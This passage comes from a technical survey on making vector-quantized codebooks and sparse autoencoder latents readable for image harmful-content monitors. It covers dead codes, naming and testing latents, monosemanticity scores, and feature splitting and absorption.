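Freezing the encoder removes the drift. A k-means codebook is then already a fixed point of VQ training, and each code is assigned at least some of the data used to fit the codebook. This is an advantage for a monitor that runs alongside a finished model. Zhao and colleagues freeze the vision encoder and the language model while the codebooks train, but the linear layer that feeds the codebooks trains with them, so the vectors can still drift.

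### Keeping codes in use

The 2021 image tokenizer VQGAN used 44% of a codebook with 1,024 codes and 5.9% of one with 16,384, according to figures collected in *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (Chang, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Lu and colleagues give a more recent comparison on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, in which every codebook has about 65,000 codes. They measure quality with rFID, which compares the statistics of decoded images with those of the originals.

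| Quantizer | Codes used | rFID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VQGAN | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| VQGAN with moving averages | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| VQGAN-FC, 128 numbers per code | 1.4% | 5.33 |
| VQGAN-FC, 8 numbers per code | 100% | 2.63 |
| FSQ, a fixed grid | 100% | 2.80 |
| LFQ, signs only | 100% | 2.88 |
| SimVQ, one linear map moves all codes | 100% | 2.39 |
| FVQ, a small network moves all codes | 100% | 2.43 |
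| NSVQ, pulls neighbouring codes along | 100% | 2.10 |

Moving averages look weak here, but on 30,000 celebrity portraits they kept 100% of 8,912 codes in use. Lu and colleagues initialized those codebooks with k-means, and faces are much less varied than ImageNet, so the result may not carry over to a monitor that must handle any picture. VQGAN-FC also started from k-means, but the share of codes it used rounded to zero at the same codebook size with 64 numbers per code.

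Shortening the codes is a simple way to get more of them used. Chang and colleagues report that the LlamaGen tokenizer used 97% of its 16,384 codes when each had 8 numbers, and 0.29% when each had 256. Zhao and colleagues make their codes as long as the language model's input vectors and train them with the plain codebook and commitment losses. This design may leave many codes unused, so anyone who copies it should measure usage before trying to read the codes.

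SimVQ and FVQ compute the whole codebook from shared weights, so each update moves every code, even those that no input was assigned to. Chang and colleagues found that when a single linear map computed the codes, fewer stayed in use once they lowered the learning rate late in training, as is standard. Their method, FVQ, passes groups of codes through a small transformer and kept every code in use even with a codebook of 262,000. They discard the transformer after training, so it doesn't slow the finished tokenizer.

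Fixed grids have no learned codes, so few entries go unused. FSQ rounds each of six numbers to one of a few levels. With 8, 8, 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels, for example, there are 64,000 combinations. LFQ keeps only the signs of 16 numbers, which gives 65,536. However, a grid cell is not the centre of a group of similar images, so there is less reason to expect it to mean anything on its own.

NSVQ still assigns each vector to its nearest code, but it adds a loss that also pulls the other codes towards the vector. This pull weakens quickly with distance. In the ablation, the loss alone raised codebook usage from 1.4% to 99.1%. Also replacing unused codes raised usage to 100% and lowered rFID from 2.58 to 2.24. Freezing the encoder and continuing to train the rest lowered rFID to 2.10.

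Resetting codes also works without the extra loss. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) resets unused codes to an average of recent encoder outputs, which lowered reconstruction error and spread usage more evenly. *CodeBind* (Chen, Li and Han, 2026) combines resets with moving averages. Another option is to sample among the nearest codes during training instead of always taking the closest, so that other nearby codes also get updated. The cross-layer codebook for language models mentioned earlier does this, but the ImageNet comparison doesn't include such a method.

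Without a fix for unused codes, enlarging a codebook puts few additional codes to use. *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026) reports that ordinary patch quantization used 20.3% of 1,024 codes, 4.5% of 16,384 and 1.1% of 65,536. These are roughly 210, 740 and 720 codes in use, so the increase from 16,384 to 65,536 added none. The paper's own method, which assigns codes to feature channels instead of patches, kept usage above 95%.

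By 2026, image tokenizers can use all of a large codebook, but reconstruction quality still varies among the methods with full usage, with rFID in the table ranging from 2.10 to 2.88. On the celebrity portraits, moving averages with 64 long codes reached 100% usage but had an rFID of 159, compared with 23 for SimVQ at the same setting.

### How latents die

An SAE can have dead latents even when the model it is trained on is frozen. A latent at zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder weights get no gradient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists several causes, including poor starting weights and a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training. Once some latents cover the common patterns, the others may also have little left to improve in the reconstruction.

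Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many latents are dead before training begins. The cause is a large constant part in the activations. If μ is the average activation and wᵢ holds the encoder weights of latent i, the latent's input splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot h = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (h - \mu)$$

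Suppose one number in the activation is about 1,000 for every image, while the others vary by about 1 from image to image. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that number starts at −10, and the other numbers can rarely lift it above zero, so it almost never fires. If the weight is +0.01, the latent starts at +10 and fires on every image, which makes it equally useless for a monitor.

They measure the severity as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each number in the activation. The expected share of latents that start below zero on every input is

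$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations. At γ = 1 this gives one latent in 100,000, at γ = 5 about 20%, and at γ = 15 about 39%. It can't exceed 50%, because half the latents start on the positive side. TopK makes matters worse, since a positive latent can still lose to the same few stronger ones on every input. With 64 of 8,192 latents allowed, the dead share approaches 99.2%.

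Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for TopK. After training, the same SAE had almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on the protein model AlphaFold3. Dead latents also tended to be more common on vision models than on language models, so a builder can't assume that a recipe tuned on text will work on images.

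### Keeping latents alive

Older remedies try to revive dead latents during training. Resampling gives them new weights at intervals. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points those weights toward the input in the current batch with the worst reconstruction. Auxiliary losses train dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed, and ghost gradients work in a similar way. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites 2024 figures of about 65% dead latents for one SAE with 34 million latents, but only 7% for OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

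Simon and colleagues explain why auxiliary losses help on some models and not on others. A latent stuck below zero gets no gradient from these losses, so only a change in the SAE's bias can raise it above zero, and the bias learns a large average very slowly. At γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. The auxiliary loss mainly stops live latents from dying during training.

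One way to reduce dead latents is to start the bias at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant part before training begins. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training. An auxiliary loss reduced this to about 25%, and centring kept it near zero. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one four times its size. On DINOv3, a vision encoder, centring made the latents more monosemantic.

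Centring fails when nearly all the variation lies in a few directions, because only latents along those directions can get into the top K. This happened in the first layers of DINOv3 and, most severely, in a genomic model. *Whitening*, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, reduced the initial share of dead latents to zero in these cases.

*Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the SAE's weights during training instead. It reports that about 20% of the 4,096 latents were dead in standard SAEs on two small language models, and almost none were dead with its own method. The method also reduced dead latents in TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents.

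In the best current results for image encoders, very few latents are dead. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and an auxiliary loss on image embeddings from three encoders. Between 0 and 22 latents were dead on CLIP, none on a supervised vision transformer, and between 69 and 200 on SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP. The highest count, 200, is 2.4% of the latents.

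*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that vision-language agents send each other, and only 50 of its 4,096 latents ever fired. The messages may need only a small vocabulary, but according to the paper, repeated token positions, activations confined to a few directions, or failed training could produce the same count.

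A low dead count also doesn't guarantee readable latents. Jacquier and colleagues scored each latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. On CLIP and ImageNet, raising K from 32 to 128 cut the number of dead latents from 22 to 2 but lowered the average score from 0.50 to 0.42. One of their penalties usually raised both the score and the dead count. For an auditor, clearer live latents would be well worth a few dozen more dead ones.

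### Counting what is alive

The simplest measure is the share of entries that fire at least once on a fixed sample. It treats a code used once the same as a code used a million times, so it needs a measure of evenness beside it. *Perplexity* is the usual choice. If pⱼ is the share of assignments that go to code j, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

Counting the codes in use doesn't show how evenly they are used, which perplexity reflects. Four codes used equally have a perplexity of 4, but if they take 70, 10, 10 and 10% of the inputs, it falls to about 2.6, even though all four are still in use. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) gives a starker example, in which two codebooks both use every code but score 10.00 and 1.02 for evenness. Perplexity alone doesn't show how much of the codebook is in use, because four equally used codes score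 4 whether the codebook has four entries or four thousand.

In an SAE, several latents fire on each input, so their firing rates don't add up to one. Each latent's firing rate is more informative than a single perplexity, and it also shows which latents are always on.

Published shares of dead latents are hard to compare because the cut-offs differ. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* typically counts a latent as dead if it fires at a rate below one in 10,000, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) if the rate is one in a million or less, and Jacquier and colleagues only if it never fires on the test set. A latent that fires on one image in 100,000 is dead by the first standard but not the second, and it may be the most valuable latent in the dictionary if those images are bomb diagrams.

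The number of dead entries depends on the sample as much as on the cut-off. *ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs on 50,000 gradients from an image generator, all for the single concept "monster". The share of latents that fired at least once fell from 73% in a dictionary of 2,048 to 14% in one of 65,536. The number of live latents still rose from about 1,500 to 9,200, so the larger dictionary represented more directions. More latents might have fired if the data had been more varied.

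### Rare harms and silent entries

Reserving an entry for a rare concept usually does little to reduce the error that ordinary training minimises. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures of kitchen knives and 10 of knife attacks, and each attack picture is at a squared distance of 4 from the nearest kitchen entry. A separate entry for the attacks would reduce the total squared error by at most 40. A second kitchen entry that reduces the squared error by 0.01 per kitchen picture would reduce the total by 100, so training favours the second kitchen entry. The same trade-off applies to an SAE that minimises average reconstruction error.

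Codes for rare concepts also go longer without updates. Zhao and colleagues trained their codebooks on about 558,000 general image-caption pairs, in batches of eight. They used their labelled harmful images only afterwards, to identify which codes should raise an alarm. If one training picture in 10,000 showed gore, there would be about 56 such pictures, on average 1,250 steps apart. Any code for gore would have to stay in place between them while the layer feeding it changed.

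Some remedies for dead codes could make this worse. Resetting every code that goes unused for a set period may erase codes for rare content, such as gore, along with the useless ones. Resampling an SAE's dead features towards badly reconstructed inputs seems safer, because those inputs are likely to include unusual images.

Maximum perplexity isn't a sensible goal for a monitor either, because a code that mostly covers violent images has to be rarely used if those images are rare. If 128 codes were used equally, each would cover 0.78% of images. If 0.1% of images were violent, 87% of the images under a code would be harmless even if that code covered every violent one.

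A better approach is to change the training data or the loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that specialised sampling and *tilted risk*, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed inputs, improve access to rare concepts in text. For an image monitor, the obvious equivalent is to add harmful pictures during dictionary training, because labelling can't split a shared code afterwards.

Before calling an entry dead, a builder should count how often it fires on ordinary images and on a sample with a lot of harmful content, with separate counts for each type of harm. An entry that fires on gore but never on ordinary images could serve as an alarm. If an entry fires on both gore and cooking, training has probably merged the two.

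The harmful sample has to be large enough for rarely used entries to fire at least once. Zhao and colleagues suggest using 50 images per category to label codes, but an entry that fires on 2% of gory images has a 36% chance of not firing on any of 50. With 150 images, the chance falls to about 5%. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/p images to have a 95% chance of seeing an entry fire at least once, where p is the rate at which it fires.

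A code that fires on neither sample should still stay on the list. The nearest-code rule assigns every image to some code, however poor the fit, so a strange or manipulated image could activate a code that no test image did. The operator could log the first few images that activate such a code and send them to a person for review.

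## Giving entries names and testing the names

A trained codebook is a numbered list of vectors without names. Entry 87 may stand for pictures of open wounds, but someone has to work out that name from the images that activate it. An auditor who later sees "open wounds" beside an alarm will rely on the name, so a wrong name can do more harm than a missing one.

### From firing images to a tested name

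The builder collects images on which the entry fires, and a person or a language model describes what they have in common. The builder then tests the description on images that weren't used to write it. Some should show the thing described, to check that the entry fires on them. Others should be *near misses*, which look similar but lack the thing described. For an entry described as "open wounds", near misses would include raw meat, ketchup and stage make-up.

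Suppose an entry named "open wounds" fires on 45 of 50 new pictures of wounds, none of 50 random photographs, and 30 of 50 near misses, such as pictures of raw meat. "Wet red surface" is then a better name, and an alarm based on this entry would go off falsely on raw meat. Without the near misses, "open wounds" would have looked like an excellent name, because few random photographs contain anything wet and red.

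In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure for SAEs on image patches, adapting a test from language models. They divided each image into a 4-by-4 grid and had a captioning model describe each square. For each latent, they took the ten images that activated it most. They gave a language model the captions for five of these images, along with the latent's strength in each square, and had it propose a description. They then gave it captions for the other five images and five random ones, and had it use the description to predict the latent's strength in every square. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

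Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, vision encoder and dataset. In one combination, shuffling the captions lowered the score to about zero, so the descriptions contained real information. The captioning instructions may explain some of the low scores. They limited the model to describing textures, shapes and colours, and most of the resulting descriptions were generic. A latent for hostage-taking would be hard to name well under these instructions. The test also used random images instead of near misses, which makes it easier to pass.

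Sixteen people tried the same task on two latents. They averaged 0.51 on one that fired on branches and 0.63 on one that fired on water, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Over 14 test images, the model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but with so few images the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. These results modestly support letting a language model name thousands of entries, provided that people check the ones that raise alarms.

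### Why the top images mislead

Most naming methods start from the images that activate a latent most strongly, but these may not be typical. If a latent fires on 10,000 images, the top 20 may all show wounds while most of the others show tomato sauce. The builder should sample images from the whole range of activation strengths, or at least from everything above the alarm threshold. Codes have no activation strength, so the natural starting point is a random sample of the images assigned to a code. The images closest to the code may also be atypical.

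Top images also share backgrounds and other context. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of naming latents in the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. The first shows a language model the top five images. The second, called *steering*, feeds the vision encoder a blank white image, adds the latent's direction at every position inside the encoder, and asks the language model what it sees. For one latent, the top images gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a description of thin branches with dark berries.

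Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents in each encoder for which the two methods' scores differed most. With a heat map laid over the top images, the image-based method named an animal for 125 latents that steering described as background. Inspection by hand often supported the background description. Hiding everything outside the firing region reduced the count to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. Because these latents were chosen for their large score differences, the problem is presumably less common among latents in general. Still, a monitor could easily end up with a latent named "surgery" that responds to green hospital walls.

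To test the names, Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw each description and measured how often the drawing activated the latent more than a random photograph did. On Gemma 3, names from steering scored 68%, names from the top images with heat maps 79%, and names from both together 84%, where chance is 50%. The test can miss contextual mistakes. If a latent responds to branches but is named "bird on a branch", the drawing will still contain a branch and may activate it. Agreement between a steering name and an image-based name is still useful evidence, because the image-based names scored higher on this test when the two agreed.

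People can also help distinguish real parts of a concept from things that merely appear beside it. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) asked 32 people whether a highlighted region was a valid part of a named concept. They approved the method's learned links more often than links based on how frequently two latents fired together.

A description can also be accurate without being specific. "Dark red area" fits an entry for blood, one for velvet curtains and one for wine, and all three could pass a test that examines each entry separately. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a test that could catch this. From the top 20 images for a latent, the test selects the five least alike, and a medical vision-language model describes what they share. In a separate call, the model ranks five descriptions,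 one of which is the true one, so guessing gives the true description an average rank of 3. For a monitor, the four wrong descriptions should come from entries that fire on similar-looking images, because descriptions of unrelated images are easy to tell apart.

Entries in some dictionaries can be named directly with words. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains features that respond to both images and text, then names each feature after the words that activate it most, chosen from a list of 98,619. For most features, these words matched the images that activated the feature most. Single words work well for simple concepts such as "dog", but they don't adequately describe a scene such as a knife held to someone's throat.

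### Changing one thing in the picture

The most demanding test changes only the thing named. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one image and striped in the other. They first found the latents whose firing best matched human labels for each attribute, allowing several latents per attribute. A latent may match "striped belly" only because striped birds tend to appear among reeds, so they then checked how the matched latents responded when the attribute changed. For the set I of latents matched to the added attribute, the response is

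$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I} z_i$$

where zᵢ is 1 if latent i fires on the original image and 0 if not, and ẑᵢ is the same for the changed image. A result of 1 means that the change switched the set on. The latents for the attribute that disappeared should give −1.

Klotz and colleagues also ran their metrics on SAEs with random weights. A larger dictionary has more latents, so even an untrained one will contain some that match a label by chance. Of the metrics they evaluated, only the matching score and the change test reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger trained dictionaries matched the labels better but often responded less well to the changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size. For a harmful-content monitor, a builder could edit a picture of a man holding a telephone so that he holds a gun, then check whether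 the entry named "gun" switches on. The same test would work equally well for codes.

### Codes that resist naming

Tamkin and colleagues found that individual codes in a language model can have clear meanings, but the evidence for image codes is less encouraging. The main negative result comes from Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. They studied IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how a game will unfold, on Crafter, a game that resembles Minecraft. IRIS represents each frame with codes from a codebook of 512.

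Researchers used Grad-CAM, a standard method, to make a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to each code the agent used in a frame. They cropped the frame to the highlighted regions and passed the crops through an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs to get a vector for each crop. They measured a code's consistency as the average cosine similarity between its crops' vectors and the mean of those vectors. If a code stood for trees, its crops should be much more alike than random ones, but for most codes the crops were hardly more alike than random ones.

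A few codes had recognisable content, such as grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory. Others had several separate clusters of image crops, so no single name would fit. Heat maps for the same code also tended to highlight the same part of the screen, whatever was there, so some codes may have depended more on position than on content.

The study has serious limits. About 90% of the heat maps were entirely zero, and Eaton and colleagues discarded them. The remaining 205,231 included 477 of the 512 codes, but the result covers only the tenth of cases in which the method produced an answer. A classifier trained on photographs may also perform poorly on small crops of game graphics. The study didn't compare the codes with an SAE on the same agent, so it doesn't show that latents would have done better.

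Eaton and colleagues suggest that the network itself was the cause. Its encoder was deep enough for every vector to draw on the whole frame before quantization, and training required only that the codes together reproduce the frame, so nothing in training favored giving each object its own code. A monitor's patch codes could easily have the same problem, because attention in a vision transformer also lets each patch vector draw on the whole image. The study shows that quantization doesn't guarantee nameable codes, but a codebook trained differently might still have them.

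### Concepts spread over many codes

In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in combinations of codes. Their method, CORTEX, starts with a classifier that takes codes as input instead of pixels. They trained it on images from VQGAN, which generates each image from a 16-by-16 grid of codes. Given the vectors for those codes, the best version identified the correct class out of 1,000 for 53.07% of images and ranked it in the top five for 77.73%.

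Four ordinary classifiers given the finished images were right 56 to 59% of the time. The small gap between their accuracy and the code reader's suggests that the codes preserve most of the information about what the picture shows, although the code reader had the advantage of training on generated images. It is still hard to find which codes carry that information.

Yang and colleagues measured how much a small change in each code's vector would change the reader's confidence in a class. They listed the 20 most influential codes in each image, then kept the 100 that appeared most often in those lists to represent the class. To test these sets, they covered the matching patches in new images and ran ordinary classifiers on the result. With the ResNet50 classifier, covering about 42 patches per image reduced accuracy by 46.6 percentage points. Covering the patches for the 100 most frequent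 codes in the class took about 64 patches per image and reduced accuracy by 41.9 points. The codes chosen for their influence on the reader therefore mattered more than the most frequent ones, though the difference was modest.

They also used the method to look for bias in DALL-E mini, an image generator. They generated 10,000 pictures of white doctors and 10,000 of black doctors, trained a classifier to tell them apart, and kept ten codes linked to each group. In 2,000 pictures generated from "A doctor in the hospital", the codes linked to white doctors appeared 8.55 times per image and those linked to black doctors 2.32 times. The gap shrank to 4.80 versus 2.35 when they built the two sets from five influential codes per image instead of 20.

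The generator did mostly draw white male doctors from that prompt, so the counts are consistent with the pictures. But some of the codes linked to white doctors may represent pale walls or coats, which would appear often in any hospital picture, rather than skin. Counting the same codes in the pictures of explicitly white and black doctors would help to show which explanation is right.

If concepts are spread over many patch codes, naming codes one at a time produces descriptions like "curved dark edge", which may be accurate but don't help an auditor decide what to flag. Naming combinations is impractical, since Zhao and colleagues' 16,000 patch codes already form about 128 million pairs.

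A trained reader avoids this problem but loses much of the codebook's appeal. It finds only concepts that someone has labelled, and it is itself a neural network that the auditor can't read directly. The set of codes for a concept also depends on which reader found it. CORTEX's transformer reader was less accurate, and covering its sets generally had less effect. An auditor can still inspect the patches behind a decision, but the names reflect what the reader learned to detect as much as what the codes mean.

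A whole-image code avoids the problem because it stands for the entire picture, so the builder can give it one name and test that name with near misses. But only 128 codes would have to cover every possible picture, so many names would have to be as broad as "several people indoors".

### Measuring how focused a latent is

For SAEs, there is a widely used way to check whether latents are focused enough to name at all. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, defined a *monosemanticity score* (MS) that measures how similar a latent's images are to one another. A separate vision encoder acts as the judge and gives the cosine similarity s_nm between images n and m. The latent's values are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If ã_n is the rescaled value on image n, the score is a weighted average over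 all pairs:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a latent fires fully on two pictures of wounds and at half strength on a picture of a tomato. The wound pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the tomato. The three pairs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5. Without the tomato it would be 0.9. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, but its text describes a weighted average, and latents that rarely fire could not reach the reported scores under the printed formula.

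Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement in a study with 71 people. In each of 1,000 questions, participants saw the top 16 images for each of two neurons or latents and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three answers agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were nearly equal and over 90% when they were far apart. This is good evidence that the score tracks how similar the top images look, but the study didn't test whether people can name the latent correctly or whether the name holds for weaker activations.

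On CLIP, SAE latents scored far higher than the original neurons, but the headline figures are for the best latents. In the widest SAEs on CLIP's last layer, the best latent scored 1.00, while the average was 0.13. Averages were highest, at 0.23, in SAEs of medium width. A builder can choose the highest-scoring latents for alarms, but can't assume that they will include one for a particular hazard, such as gore.

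The comparison with the original neurons is also less favourable to SAEs than it looks. The original neurons all scored about 0.01, with almost no variation. Most SAE latents are at exactly zero for most images, and the score gives those images no weight. An ordinary neuron is rarely at its lowest value, so almost every pair of images counts, and its score ends up close to the average similarity of all images. Comparing only the top images for each latent or neuron would be fairer.

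Pach and colleagues also showed that latents affect what a multimodal model reports. They gave LLaVA a blank image, switched on one latent at a time and asked for a one-word description. The similarity between the word and the latent's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259, compared with 0.185 for random class names and 0.283 for correct ones. In another test, they turned down a latent for knives while LLaVA described a cutting board with knives and strawberries. The model first called the knives wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but still described the strawberries. This is much stronger evidence for the name "knife" than the latent's top images alone.

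### What the score leaves out

The monosemanticity score (MS) depends heavily on which encoder is used to measure image similarity. On CLIP's last layer, the same SAEs averaged between 0.12 and 0.23 with DINOv2 and between 0.54 and 0.62 with a smaller CLIP model. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) explains that some encoders place all images close together, which makes any group of images look alike. The average similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP, and MS followed the same order.

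Their alternative needs no judge. For each image, they list the latents that fire above their average level. The similarity between two images is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one image activates "knife", "hand" and "kitchen" and another activates "knife", "kitchen" and "plate", the similarity is 2/4. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images on which it fires.

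To test whether such scores predict anything useful, Filus and Pokuciński trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on each SAE's latents and then deleted the latents it relied on most for a class. Deleting a few latents should reduce accuracy more if each concept is concentrated in few latents. Across 18 SAEs on CLIP, the correlation between the new score and the accuracy lost by deleting four latents was 0.86, compared with 0.65 for MS. On DINOv3, MS did slightly better. The choice of score therefore matters most when the scoring uses an encoder like CLIP.

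Both scores favour narrow concepts over broad ones, which is a drawback for harmful content. A latent that fires on every kind of violence, from boxing to bombings, covers very different images and would get a low score even if it never made a mistake. In Pach and colleagues' results for an SAE with nested groups of latents, trained on pictures of plants and animals, latents in the broadest group averaged 0.06 and those in the most specific group averaged 0.24. A builder who kept only high-scoring latents could throw away the most useful general ones.

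Image labels can be used to test whether a latent represents a broad concept. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this with WordNet, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy. For each latent, they found the smallest WordNet category containing every image class on which it fired, then calculated what share of that category's classes it covered. A latent that fires on every type of whale and nothing else scores 1. On DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 latents scored above 0.99, including ones for whales, warships and woodwind instruments, compared with 6 of as many random directions. Only about one latent in a thousand passed. The test is strict, since a single stray class can sharply lower a score.

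In text models, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the distribution of each latent's values differs between labelled concepts. On a dataset with 14 topics, the average score was 0.41 for ordinary neurons and 0.68 for a large SAE. Part of the gain may come from rare latents, because any latent that fires on only one concept automatically gets the top score. About 18% of the most active latents in a smaller SAE were still shared by all four parts of speech tested, compared with 38% for neurons.

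These measures are not interchangeable. Chiaburu and colleagues found no clear relationship between MS and their own test of descriptions. Their MS values, for SAEs on patches, were also much lower than those of Pach and colleagues. Pach and colleagues found that scores rose when fewer latents fired, but on bird photographs, Chiaburu and colleagues' scores fell from 0.050 with half the latents active to 0.009 with under 1% active. Dividing by the number of pairs, as in the printed formula, would produce this pattern, so the two studies may have calculated different quantities under the same name.

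### Comparing codes with latents

It would be a mistake to set Eaton and colleagues' inconsistent codes against Pach and colleagues' focused latents and conclude that SAEs are more readable. The studies used different networks, images and judges. One examined crops from a game and the other whole photographs. Even the scales differ. If all the image vectors u₁, …, u_n have length 1 and their mean is ū, then

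$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(u_i, \bar u) = \lVert \bar u \rVert, \qquad \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} u_i \cdot u_j = \lVert \bar u \rVert^2$$

Eaton and colleagues' measure corresponds to the left side. MS is close to the right side when a latent fires equally on many images. The same group of images could therefore score 0.5 on one scale and 0.25 on the other.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable because they compare like with like. IRIS codes have been tested against random crops, latents against random directions, and trained SAEs against untrained ones, but none of these tests compares codes with latents. Tamkin and colleagues compared codes with neurons, and the human study of the cross-layer codebook for language models was on text.

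Pach and colleagues' SAE with K = 1 is the closest comparison to a codebook, because it gives each image a single latent, much as a codebook gives it a single code. On CLIP's whole-image vector, its latents averaged 0.37, compared with 0.16 at K = 20 and 0.07 at K = 50. Allowing only one entry per image evidently doesn't make entries incoherent. The problem with the IRIS codes may instead come from the jointly trained encoder or the use of several codes per frame. The SAE with K = 1 did lose more detail, reproducing 31% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 67% at K = 20.

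A direct test would fit a codebook and an SAE with the same number of entries to the same vectors from a frozen encoder. It should compare whole-image codes with latents on the whole-image vector, and patch codes with latents on patches. It should also compute MS with the same judge for both and ignore the latents' activation strengths. The most useful result for a monitor would be how often each entry's name remains correct on the near misses, because that predicts how often an auditor will read a false explanation.

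## Finding concepts that are split across entries or missing from them

An entry can pass every near-miss test and still cover only part of its concept. If an entry named "weapon" activates only on weapons, it will raise no false alarms, but the monitor will miss any weapon that doesn't activate it. These gaps are easy to overlook because an auditor who looks only at the images that activate an entry never sees the ones that should have activated it but didn't.

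### One concept, several latents

*Feature splitting* occurs when one concept spreads over several entries, each covering part of its cases. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described it in SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. They widened the dictionary from 512 latents to over 131,000 and found families of related latents. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, split into three latents with narrower roles.

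Splitting does little harm if the auditor finds every piece. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B had one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both were easy to identify, and some users might prefer them separate.

If an auditor stops searching too early, they can miss latents that represent part of a concept. Suppose "weapon" is split across four latents that fire on 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of weapon images, with no overlap. An auditor who finds only the first two can catch at most 75% of weapon images.

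Chanin and colleagues detect splits by adding latents one at a time to a linear probe. They count a new split whenever the probe's F1 score rises by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are right, with recall, the share of true cases caught. If the four weapon latents never fire on anything else, precision is 1 and F1 is 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall:

| Latents used | Weapon images caught | F1 |
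|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.00 |

Each addition clears the threshold, so the test would find all four. It would miss a latent that covered only the remaining 4% of weapon images, because F1 would rise by just 0.02. For a monitor, it is safer to go through the labelled weapon images on which no flagged latent fires and see what they have in common. Each added latent also brings false alarms, so four latents that each fire on 0.5% of harmless images could together flag up to 2% of them.

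### A general latent with holes in it

In *feature absorption*, a general entry doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific entry activates in its place. Chanin and colleagues discovered this by studying how Gemma 2 2B identifies the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", and a latent for that particular word fired instead.

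They then checked whether the "short" latent was supplying the missing information. Its direction was only slightly aligned with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before switching it off, doing so had little effect.

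Chanin and colleagues showed the cause in a toy model by training an SAE with four latents on data made from four known features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. But when the second feature appeared only together with the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of both features' directions.

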